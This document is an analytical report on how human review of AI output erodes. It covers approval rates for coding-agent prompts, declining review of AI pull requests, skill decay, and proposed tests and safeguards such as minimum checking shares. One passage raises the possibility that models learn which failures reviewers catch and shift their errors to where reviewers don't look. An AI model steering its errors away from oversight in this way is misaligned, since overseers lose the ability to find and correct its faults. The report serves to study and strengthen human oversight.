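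The reliance rule in the worked example, *v*/(*v* + *v*₀), allows for both effects. A more reliable AI lowers seen error, *v*, and a heavier workload raises *v*₀, the level of seen error at which people check half the outputs.

The rule leaves out how long reviewers have been checking. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Reviewers checking an AI that seldom errs may therefore miss more of its errors as they go on, which would temporarily lower *s* even if they had forgotten nothing.

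### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A refusal roughly means that the user noticed an error, so the fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users check less, that the agent proposes fewer bad commands, or both. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

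Planting a fault helps separate these explanations. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

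Most people who read such a command should recognise the danger, so the catch rate here is probably close to the checking share. If so, checking fell by about 70% within a single session, much faster than people lose a skill. It fell while the testers had nothing dangerous to find, as the reliance rule predicts when *v* is zero, but boredom would have had the same effect. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. None of the testers had their own code at stake, so real users may well be more careful. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check.

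Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a longer period. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently rather than less.

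That may be partly right, but some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals, since someone asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Reliance can also persist after users become warier, because they may have saved it as a setting and must remember to change it back. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approvals or disabled further prompts about shell commands, which act directly on the computer.

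How carefully people check may depend on what they are checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. A single checking share for a whole team therefore averages over outputs that people treat very differently.

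### Reviewing an agent's code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

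Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). But reviewers often comment because something is wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and accept that the agents may have improved.

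### When output grows faster than attention

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total output tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

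The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The checking share seems to have fallen because output grew while reviewers' attention stayed about the same.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in public AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. With a constant number of comments, that increase alone would have lowered the rate to 35%. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use, so counting reviews alone would not have shown the change.

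In the reliance rule, *v*/*v*₀ equals *h*/(1 − *h*). If a commented review counts as an independent examination, *h* at He and colleagues' company fell from 0.39 to 0.21, and *v*/*v*₀ fell from 0.64 to 0.27. If seen error didn't change, *v*₀ rose 2.4-fold. In the worked example with *k* at 20, a 2.7-fold rise in *v*₀ makes the working state disappear. This doesn't show that the company is close to collapse, because nobody knows its *k*, its seen error may have changed, and some reviewers read code carefully without commenting.

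The company's reviewers may not have lost any skill either. The skill equation predicts a loss when the share of outputs people examine halves, but these reviewers did as many careful reviews each month as before.

### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden surge in broken code, but people can only revert faults that someone has noticed. If 4% of accepted changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, they revert 2% of changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 2%. People who read less of the code will probably notice fewer of its faults, so the revert rate can stay level while faults increase, for the same reason that seen error can.

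Developers can also repair a fault without reverting code. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They also note that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain, and they do not rule out harm to quality.

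### After a visible failure

People can start checking again very quickly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, let 40 people watch videos while riding in a simulated self-driving car. On one of the three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The drivers watched the road more as soon as the swerving began, and went back to watching it less as soon as it stopped. Ebinger and colleagues had expected the extra monitoring to fade slowly. Trust also fell immediately but took longer to recover.

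If reviewers behave like these drivers, they will be more careful after a serious bug, but only for about as long as it takes to fix. The comparison is loose because each drive lasted only 15 minutes, and because drivers can see a swerve as it happens, while reviewers may not learn of a missed fault for weeks, if ever.

Trust doesn't always follow reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' trust in an automatic aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance. Knowing about failures may not make people more careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, though this may be because heavy users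 hear about more incidents.

None of these studies shows how long approval habits last. Yu and colleagues had at most 207 days of data and didn't test whether people were more careful after a break from reviewing agents. People could therefore adjust their checking over seconds, hours or months, which leaves η, the speed of adjustment, uncertain. They may also reduce their checking faster or slower than they resume it, but the worked example uses the same η for both.

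### What a better reviewer adds to the next model

A developer could measure how much review improves the AI by training copies of one model on the work of better and worse reviewers, then comparing the copies' error rates. Such experiments seem to be rare. Studies of reviewers usually measure only the quality of the labels, which are the answers the next model would learn from.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. They scored each box by its overlap with a reference box, with 100% for a perfect match. The model's boxes scored 86.9%, and people's corrections raised this to 88.3%. Another group, who also saw colours marking how unsure the model was about each box's edges, raised it to 89.0%.

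Without the uncertainty colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the uncertain ones alone. With the colours, they edited the low-uncertainty boxes less and the uncertain ones more. This helps as long as the model assigns high uncertainty to the boxes it gets wrong. If it assigns low uncertainty to a wrong box, the colour will steer people away from correcting it.

Without the colours, people removed about 11% of the model's shortfall from 100%, and with them they removed 16%. A training set built from the reviewed boxes would therefore still have contained most of the model's errors. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues showed how attention affects labels, but they did not train a new model on the corrected boxes to see how the labels would affect it.

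A developer could measure the second effect with three copies of a model that gets 10% of its outputs wrong. In an invented example, the first copy learns from reviewers who catch 60% of errors, the second learns from reviewers who catch 30%, and the third gets no corrections. After one release, their error rates are 5%, 8% and 11%. In the worked example's error equation, corrections lower the error rate by *cqe* per unit of time, here one release. The first two copies differ by three points, so the correction speed, *c*, is 0.03/(0.3 × 0.1), or 1 per release.

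The third copy shows how fast the AI drifts without correction. If its error rate would level off at 30%, the drift speed, *a*, is 0.01/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.05 per release, and *k* is 1/0.05, or 20.

This estimate depends heavily on the small rise in the third copy's error rate. If the rise were half a percentage point instead of one, *k* would be 40. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% takes about 58,000 outputs from each copy, according to the sample-size formula for seeded errors. Automatic tests could check that many, but human auditors probably couldn't.

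### Random errors and errors that follow the AI

The effect of wrong labels depends on which tasks they fall on as well as how many there are. Suppose an AI handles ten kinds of task, with 100 examples of each, and always makes the same mistake on one kind, so 100 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of the wrong outputs and approve all the other outputs, and the developer trains the next version on the resulting 1,000 examples.

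The training set is 94% correct, but all 60 wrong answers are for the same kind of task, where they outnumber the 40 right ones. A model that learns the most common answer to each kind of task will repeat the mistake and still get 10% of outputs wrong.

Now suppose people write the answers themselves, without seeing the AI's, and make 60 random mistakes. This training set is also 94% correct, but each kind of task has about six wrong answers and 94 right ones, so the same model learns to get everything right.

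More data further reduces the harm from random errors, but not from errors copied from the AI. With ten times as many examples, copies of the mistake would still outnumber right answers by 600 to 400.

Training averages out random errors only to the extent that the model learns the most common answer. A model that gave answers in the same proportions as its training data would get 6% of outputs wrong in both cases. Real models probably fall in between.

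The model that learns the most common answer would not improve if the reviewers in the first case caught 45 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 40, but it would stop making the mistake if they caught 55. The benefit of better review may therefore come in steps, at a different catch rate for each kind of error.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this distinction. Their walking robots coped with a minority of randomly reversed signals, while their language model learnt a consistent mistake. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

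Averaging may also have occurred in the street-scene study, where the model's boxes matched the reference better than the dataset's original labels did (86.9% vs. 84.7%). This could happen if the errors in the training labels were random and the model averaged some of them out.

Reviewers' errors are likely to follow the AI's, because reviewers usually see its answer first. In Shi and colleagues' study, seeing a model's suggestions made raters less likely to be right where the model was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that models learn which failures people are likely to detect. If so, training would shift the remaining errors to places where reviewers don't look, and *k* would fall over time.

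A developer can estimate how many label errors are of this kind by auditing a sample of labels and counting the wrong ones that repeat the AI's original mistake.

### What the evidence fixes

The table covers the worked example and its variants. "Sign" means that the evidence shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Only *z*, the fraction of reviewers' missed errors that other checks catch, has a measured value, and it comes from Anthropic's experiment alone. People approved 910 of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 800 of those, or 88%. In the error equation, a blocked command counts towards *z* only if the developer also uses it to correct the AI.

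| Parameter | Best available evidence | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of skill change, λ | Studies of doctors, pilots and surgical trainees | Sign for losing skill, nothing for regaining it after a lapse |
| Skill floor, *f* | Surgical trainees tested for up to a year | Nothing |
| Drift speed, *a*, and uncorrected error, *E* | No direct measurements | Nothing, not even whether an uncorrected AI gets worse |
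| Correction speed, *c* | Model training on right and wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Sign |
| Correction strength, *k* = *c*/*a* | Depends on the two rows above | Nothing |
| Speed of change in checking, η | Simulated driving (Ebinger and colleagues) and planted commands (Anthropic) | Nothing, since the time scales range from seconds to hours |
| Seen error at which people check half, *v*₀ | Review under a growing workload (He and colleagues) | Sign: it rises with workload |
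| Sharpness of the response to errors found, *n* | Experiments with more and less reliable automation | Sign of the response, nothing about its sharpness |
| Harm from training on missed errors, *j* | Model training on wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Sign |
| Errors missed by reviewers that other checks catch, *z* | Planted commands (Anthropic) | Value: 0.88 for one product and one kind of error |

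## Testing whether a threshold exists

Researchers have measured too few of the parameters to calculate whether a real review team has a tipping threshold. They can instead look for behaviour that a smooth decline can't produce. Falling skill and rising error aren't evidence of a threshold, because they happen with or without one.

The clearest sign of a threshold is that teams working under the same conditions settle into one of two stable states, depending on which side of the threshold they started on. If the system had only one equilibrium, they would end up alike wherever they started. But it is hard to ensure that the conditions are the same. For example, a department that approves everything may just have tighter deadlines than one that checks carefully.

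A sudden drop while conditions change slowly is weaker evidence of a threshold, because a steep but smooth change, like the one in the lake equation with an exponent of 3, can look like a jump.

Failure to recover after someone reverses the change is better evidence, but only if the observer waits long enough. Suppose skill follows the worked example's equation with a half-life of about 36 weeks, and a manager lowers the checking share from 90% to 30% over a year, then raises it back over the next. As the share passes 60%, skill is 0.84 on the way down and 0.59 on the way up. The equation has only one equilibrium, so this gap comes from skill lagging behind the share, although it looks like hysteresis. If each change takes ten years, the two values are 0.66 and 0.54. Making the change even slower would keep shrinking the gap towards zero, which would not happen if a second stable state were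 causing it.

### A good fit to falling mathematics scores

For their main empirical test, Park and colleagues fitted their skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of reliance. The scores come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946).

But they fitted only half of their model. They took internet adoption from records instead of letting it respond to skill, and the threshold depends on that response. For any fixed adoption between 0 and 100%, the right-hand side of the skill equation is a downward-opening parabola, positive at zero skill and negative at full skill, so it crosses zero once in between. The fitted equation therefore has one equilibrium, however well it matches the scores.

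The model's long-run predictions are also hard to believe. With the fitted values, equilibrium skill is 0.70 when adoption is 50%, 0.14 when it is 75%, and below 0.01 when it is 90%. Adoption in Sweden had reached 97% by 2022, so if the model is right, Swedish students will eventually lose nearly all their mathematical skill. The scores don't test this prediction because they cover only two decades of a very slow change.

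The R² is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation is probably between countries. Suppose the standard deviation is 45 points between countries' averages and 12 points within each country. A model in which no country ever changed would then have an R² of 0.93.

Park and colleagues also compare models by BIC, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better). Their equation has three parameters and a BIC of 521. Separate straight lines for each country fit more closely, with an R² of 0.981, but their 30 parameters raise their BIC to 541. However, the equation also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries, which the three parameters don't include. Counting these would add about 69 to its BIC and put it last.

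More recent scores have fallen faster than the equation allows. Even at full adoption, modeled skill falls by only 0.4% a year, or about two points, assuming that the fitted speeds are per year. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that the average across OECD countries fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and by another 9 between 2022 and 2025, or three to four points a year.

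A faster fall could be the start of a collapse, but it could also have other causes. The OECD blamed pandemic school closures for only part of the fall up to 2022, according to Gulf News' *Mathematics, reading skills in unprecedented decline in teenagers*. Park and colleagues point out that scores were falling before the pandemic, but by their figures only 11 of the 28 points lost since 2003 were lost by 2018. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, notes that longer screen time and less reading for pleasure coincided with weaker literacy. Countries with the largest falls in reading also tended to have the largest falls in mathematics.

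The fall is also uneven. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that science scores stayed level between 2022 and 2025, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that mathematics scores in the United States did not change significantly. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores have fallen since 2015 by 22 points in OECD countries and 8 points elsewhere. This difference would be consistent with internet adoption harming scores if adoption is higher in OECD countries, but those countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

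Average scores kept falling after schools reopened. The students who took the test in 2025 were about ten when schools closed, so the closures may have affected them directly, and their scores don't necessarily show a failure to recover.

### Predictions that data could refute

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit their model to a learner's records. In each period, the learner does a batch of similar tasks and hands some of them to the AI. The share handed over measures reliance, and the errors on the rest measure skill. Because learners choose which tasks to keep, Huang and Vishnoi recommend picking some tasks at random for the learner to do without AI. Changes between periods show how fast the learner forgets and how fast reliance responds.

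In a made-up example, the AI's skill is 0.8. Over four periods, the learner's reliance rises from 20% to 38% and their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The fitted saddle is at a reliance of about 9.5%, and the boundary is even lower for someone less skilled than the AI. The learner started at 20%, so they were already in the low-skill basin.

This procedure can't test whether the basins exist, because the equations have two basins for any positive speeds and any imperfect AI. A steady decline without a threshold could produce the same results over the four periods. Measurement error is also a problem. If each of the 50 tasks per period is scored right or wrong, the first skill estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the whole decline.

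The main test of a threshold is whether it predicts how learners change later. Learners above the fitted boundary should rely on the AI more and lose skill, while learners below it should rely on it less and gain skill. Requiring some practice early on should move some learners near the boundary to the better outcome, and a more capable AI should lower the boundary. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their explanation would be in doubt if a learner's position relative to the boundary did not predict later skill, if early reliance made no difference among equally skilled beginners, or if a better AI did not move the boundary as predicted. An effect of early reliance would support a threshold only weakly, because early reliance also affects skill for a while in a smooth model without one. Similar learners who keep moving apart would be much harder to explain without a threshold.

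Frigerio and colleagues' model makes predictions about populations. They depend on ρ, the speed of skill change relative to the speed at which people change their habits, which Frigerio and colleagues also write as

ρ = ln 2 × τ / half-life

The half-life is that of an unpractised skill, and τ is 1 divided by the sum of the rates at which people start and stop using AI. If people work alone for an average of a year before starting to use AI, and use it for an average of a year before stopping, τ is six months. With a half-life of three months, ρ is 0.693 × 6/3, or 1.39. The average skill gap between people who work alone and AI users should then be ρ/(1 + ρ), or 58%, of the range between the floor and full skill. With a floor of 0.2, the gap is 0.46.

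The estimate of ρ depends heavily on the half-life. Half-lives of 35 weeks and 6.6 weeks both fit the Polish colonoscopy result, but with the same τ they give a ρ of about 0.5 and 2.7, respectively. The higher value is close to the ρ of about 2.8 at which the second stable state disappears in one of Frigerio and colleagues' main cases.

They also derive a relation that doesn't require anyone to estimate ρ. If *x* is the share of people using AI and *f* is the skill floor, then

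gap = variance of skill / [(1 − f) x(1 − x)]

If 40% of people use AI, the floor is 0.2, and skill has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population, the gap should be 0.09/(0.8 × 0.24), or 0.47. In the model, this holds whatever makes people switch, as long as the population has settled, so a company could check it with a single round of unaided tests. But differences in talent and noise in the tests also add to the variance. With 25 seeded errors per person, noise adds about 0.005 to the variance, which raises the predicted gap to 0.50.

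Passing either test would support the skill equation but not the threshold, because both relations also hold in populations with one stable state. Finding separate clusters of skilled and unskilled reviewers wouldn't show that a company has a threshold either, because a high ρ produces both clusters in such populations. To test for a threshold, the company would have to compare whole teams.

### An experiment on the whole loop

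Nobody seems to have run an experiment that could find a threshold in the full loop. A company could run one with teams that review the same kind of output, such as code for an unfamiliar codebase. To vary the teams' starting skill, it would train a random half of them for several weeks. It would also randomly assign each team a checking share. Every team would start with an identical copy of the AI, and the company would retrain each copy only on its own team's labels.

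| Stage | How much teams check | What the stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Set the starting points | 60%, 20% or 2%, as assigned | Whether skill and the AI's error rate follow checking |
| Release | Teams decide, with the same workload and instructions | Whether teams converge or move apart |
| Restore normal checking | 60% for everyone | How fast skill and the AI recover |
| Release again | Teams decide, under the same conditions as before | Whether the recovery lasts |

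Teams must be free to choose how much they check in the second stage because the skill equations have only one equilibrium when the checking share is fixed. The last stage helps show whether there are one or two stable states. Suppose a team from the 2% group never resumes checking in the second stage. If there are two stable states, a long enough period of normal checking can move the team across the boundary between them, and it will keep checking when released again. If there is only one, the team will drift back toward the state it was approaching before.

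The experiment could fail without the 2% group, because convergence rules out a boundary only between the starting points that the company tried. In the worked example with *k* at 20, a team that checks 5% of outputs until everything settles returns to the working state once released, while a team that checks 3% does not. With only the 60% and 20% groups, the company would see them converge and miss the second stable state.

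Half of the teams in each group should review a copy of the AI that never changes. If the groups move apart only when the copies learn from their teams, retraining is the cause. If they also move apart with unchanging copies, the reviewers' own behaviour is enough to cause the split. The company could also test for a jump by lengthening some extra teams' queues in small steps and then shortening them by the same steps.

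The number of teams matters more than the number of seeded errors. If catch rates within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups takes about nine teams in each. Testing three checking shares, each with learning and unchanging copies, would take 54 teams.

### Duration and confounders

Each stage must last long enough for skill to settle. After three half-lives, skill has moved seven-eighths of the way to its new level, so four stages take 12 half-lives. That is about 18 months with a half-life of 6.6 weeks, but eight years with one of 35 weeks. Each stage also needs several rounds of retraining. The company could save time by using beginners as its low-skill teams instead of waiting for experts to forget, but lapsed experts may relearn at a different speed than beginners learn.

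Unaided tests could distort the result because they also give reviewers practice. A team that checks 2% of 1,000 monthly outputs examines 20 items. A monthly test of 100 items would raise that to 120, enough to move the team in the worked example across the boundary. The company should therefore give full tests to only a few randomly chosen reviewers at a time. Seeding errors in the normal queue doesn't force anyone to practise.

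As an AI improves, its remaining errors may get harder to find, which would look like reviewers losing skill. So the company needs one set of seeded errors that stays equally difficult and another based on the current errors of each copy of the AI. It should also retrain some copies twice on the same labels to see how much they differ by chance. Reviewers may leave, swap tips with other teams, or work harder because they know they are in an experiment. A team that checks 2% of outputs will miss nearly every error, so someone else has to check its outputs before anyone uses them, without passing those corrections to the AI.

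### Cheaper tests

Gan and Gan propose a simpler trial in which teams would receive an automatic checking tool in random order. Researchers would measure expertise beforehand, track practice, and remove the tool at intervals to test people on known or seeded errors. They would also assign extra training at random to see whether it prevents skill from declining. The random order would separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, which the Polish study could not do.

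The trial would need large tests. Gan and Gan measure ability by the square of d′. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the standard error of this measure is about 0.8, and the loss in their illustration is 0.37 per period. Detecting that loss between two tests with 80% probability would take about 70 times as many items. If people lose the same fraction of their remaining ability each period, waiting four periods between tests would reduce the requirement to about seven times as many.

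Even a clear decline would not show that a threshold exists. The trial has no retraining, and every team keeps the tool, so it can't show whether people recover. Removing the tool from a random half of the teams for a while, then letting them choose whether to use it, would test this at little cost.

A developer could instead simulate the reviewers with a program that checks a share of the AI's outputs, finds faults with probability *s*, and updates its skill and checking share using the worked example's equations. A small open model would train on corrections from tasks with known answers. This would be cheap enough to repeat from many starting points. It would show whether a real model's error rate responds to corrections as the error equation assumes and, if the simulated reviewers had blind spots, whether the model's errors become concentrated there.

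This version of the simulation can't show whether people forget, relearn or reduce their checking as assumed, because the programmer supplies those rules. If the simulation tips, the reliance rule may be the only reason, since the worked example never collapses under a gentler rule. Using language models as reviewers wouldn't solve this, because a model with fixed weights doesn't lose skill through lack of practice.

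## Keeping review on the stable side

A company can move away from its threshold without knowing where it is. Different measures act on different quantities in the loop, such as the checking share, how fast reliance changes, and reviewer skill. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from models, although two professions have required regular practice for decades.

### A minimum checking share

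In the worked example, review collapses because reviewers who find few errors stop checking. A minimum checking share, *m*, keeps *h* from falling below a set level, however few errors reviewers find. This is cruder than tying checking to audit results, but it doesn't require an audit.

Suppose *k* is 100 and a longer queue doubles *v*₀ to 0.02. The working state disappears, and without a minimum, true error rises to 30%. With a minimum, checking and skill both settle at *m*, and true error settles at

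e = E/(1 + km²)

This gives an error rate of 15% with a minimum of 10%, 6% with a minimum of 20%, and 3% with a minimum of 30%. The 10% minimum halves the error rate even though reviewers catch only 1% of errors, because this AI learns so much from each correction. With *k* at 20, the same minimums give error rates of 25%, 17% and 11%.

If *v*₀ stays at 0.01, a smaller minimum is enough, because any minimum above 4% (the checking share at the saddle) removes the collapsed state. A team with a 10% minimum finds enough errors to want to check more, and returns to the working state, where the error rate is 6.5%. If skill and checking change much faster than the AI, the error rate instead cycles between about 4% and 11%.

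Who does the checking also matters. If one reviewer in ten checks everything and the others check nothing, the average check rate is still 10%, but that reviewer has a skill of 1. The catch rate is then 10% instead of 1%, and true error settles at 2.7%. The model probably exaggerates this benefit, because skill in the model depends on the share of outputs a person checks, not the number. The team would also depend on one person. Rotating the job every few weeks would spread the practice, but if skill changes over months, nobody would check for long enough to become good at it.

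### Slower changes in reliance

Slowing changes in checking can keep an existing working state stable, as in the worked example when skill and checking would otherwise change much faster than the AI. It doesn't move the equilibria, so it can't restore a working state that has disappeared.

Huang and Vishnoi study a related measure called conservative updating. People increase their reliance at the usual speed when the AI does better than they do, but cut it α times as fast when they do better than the AI. With α at 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the high-skill basin grows. Someone with a skill of 0.6 can start with a reliance of up to roughly 0.48 and end up fully skilled, compared with roughly 0.43 without conservative updating.

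Faster cuts in reliance don't help people less skilled than the AI, because on their part of the basin boundary the AI always does better than they do, so the cuts never occur. They would benefit from slower increases in reliance, but slowing changes in both directions would harm the experts. A manager could help both groups by letting reviewers check less only after two good quarterly audits and restoring full checking after a single bad one.

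Huang and Vishnoi also consider adding friction to each use of the AI, such as an extra step before people can hand over a task. People then treat the AI as if it were less capable. With an AI skill of 0.8 and friction of 0.05, they rely on it as if its skill were 0.7, and reliance at the saddle rises from 0.11 to 0.18. Unlike conservative updating, this helps people whether they are more or less skilled than the AI.

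### Protected practice and planned outages

Practice can maintain skill even if reviewers keep checking the same amount of live output. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that requires people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. The AI had a capability of 0.9 and was also unavailable 5% of the time.

| Required practice | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
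| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but the resulting level of 0.305 is still well below 0.5, their threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule reaches that threshold. These figures don't support their description of 20% as a modest requirement that preserves most human capability.

A separate simulation varied how often the AI was unavailable. Capability ended at 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI, 0.278 with outages 20% of the time, and 0.346 with outages 25% of the time. The last figure is close to the result of the 20% practice rule, as expected, because that rule and the background outages together left people without AI about 24% of the time. In these simulations, outages help only by forcing people to practise, so a company can get the same benefit from planned outages, which it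 can schedule for a quiet week.

Reviewers could also practise on old outputs with known faults. Gan and Gan point out that exercises can replace routine work if people learn as much from them. They cite a meta-analysis in which people learnt specific medical skills better through simulation with deliberate practice than through traditional clinical training. But they warn against treating hours of training as evidence of learning.

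In the worked example, regular exercises would act like a higher skill floor. If they keep skill from falling below 0.2, a team that checks 10% of outputs has a skill of 0.28 instead of 0.1. With *k* at 100, its error rate is 7.9% instead of 15%.

### Where to send scarce reviewers

Heydari's priority rule sends review to the least accurate AI first. Most of its advantage comes from responding to what each AI has actually learnt. The rule yields 29.15 completed cases, compared with 26.62 for the best schedule fixed in advance and 26.60 for simple rotation. When the AIs can't learn, responding to events adds almost nothing.

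To use the rule, a company must therefore keep measuring each AI's error rate. Since the model leaves out forgetting, the company should also give every reviewer a minimum amount of practice before assigning the remaining time by priority.

A breast-cancer screening trial that Heydari cites directed reviewers in a similar way. AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The reading workload fell by 44.3%, with a similar cancer detection rate. These results don't show how years of such screening would affect the radiologists' skill.

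### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Skill can decline even if nobody is complacent. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation reviews work with the help of an automated checker that is unavailable 20% of the time. The organisation pays for practice and training, foresees how skill will fade, and bears the full harm of every missed error. It chooses the cheapest combination of skill maintenance and errors.

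The evidence from people and the checker is additive in d′², the square of the detection measure introduced earlier. People without special training contribute 0.25, and the reviewers' trained skill and the checker contribute the rest. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound items. The table shows the results for three checkers after a long period without failures.

| Checker's d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' trained skill (d′²) | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
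|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, d′ is √(0.25 + 0.48 + 16), or 4.09, and the organisation detects 99.3% of errors. If this checker fails, d′ drops to √0.73, or 0.85, and detection to 21.5%. An organisation with the weakest checker detects only 86.8% of errors in normal times but still detects 75.0% when the checker fails.

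The organisation lets skill fade because, while a good checker is working, more skill hardly improves detection, so practice is no longer worthwhile. On average this is a sensible choice. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. This is a serious weakness if the worst errors come during failures, for instance because a software change both disables the checker and introduces bugs.

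If the organisation must be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker, its costs with the best checker rise by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still less than half its cost of 1.835 with the weakest checker, so the illustration supports buying the best checker and spending some of the savings on skill. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain that skill voluntarily. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

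All these figures depend on invented parameters. The recovery within ten periods also assumes that the organisation notices the failure at once and that new training takes effect one period later.

### How large the reserve must be

If training takes longer to help, reviewers need spare skill at the start to last until it does. Gan and Gan give an example in which the organisation needs a skill of 1, skill falls by 10% per period, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. The reviewers must cover the period of the failure and the next three. By the last of these, their skill has fallen three times, to 0.9³ = 0.729 of its starting level. They therefore need to start with

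1/0.9³ = 1.372

In general, if a fraction *p* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the reserve is the required skill divided by *p*^(*L* − 1). With a loss of 15% per period, the reserve in the example rises to 1.63.

The reserve can be converted into a test score. Detecting half of all errors with a 5% false-alarm rate takes a trained skill of 2.46, so the reserve is 2.46 × 1.372, or 3.37. A team with that much skill detects about 60% of errors, so a team that must still detect 50% three periods into a failure should score about 60% in unaided tests beforehand.

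Training already under way reduces the reserve a team needs. If new reviewers who add 0.2 to the team's skill arrive two periods after the failure, the team in the original example can start with a skill of 1.125 instead of 1.372. Practice during the failure would also help, because reviewers without a checker have to examine more themselves.

Accepting more false alarms raises detection immediately. With the best checker unavailable, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no change in d′. It also creates extra work on sound outputs. If 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, false alarms rise from 48 to 192, and someone has to re-examine or delay each one.

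A company may not need a human reserve if it has a second independent check or can postpone the decision until the checker works again.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US regulators already require some people who work with automation to practise regularly. The table summarises two rules as they stood in mid-July 2026 in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The first column comes from *Operators' Licenses* and the second from *Pilot qualification*.

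| | Operators of nuclear power reactors | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days |
| What counts | Holding a licensed position on the shift crew and carrying out its duties | Takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator |
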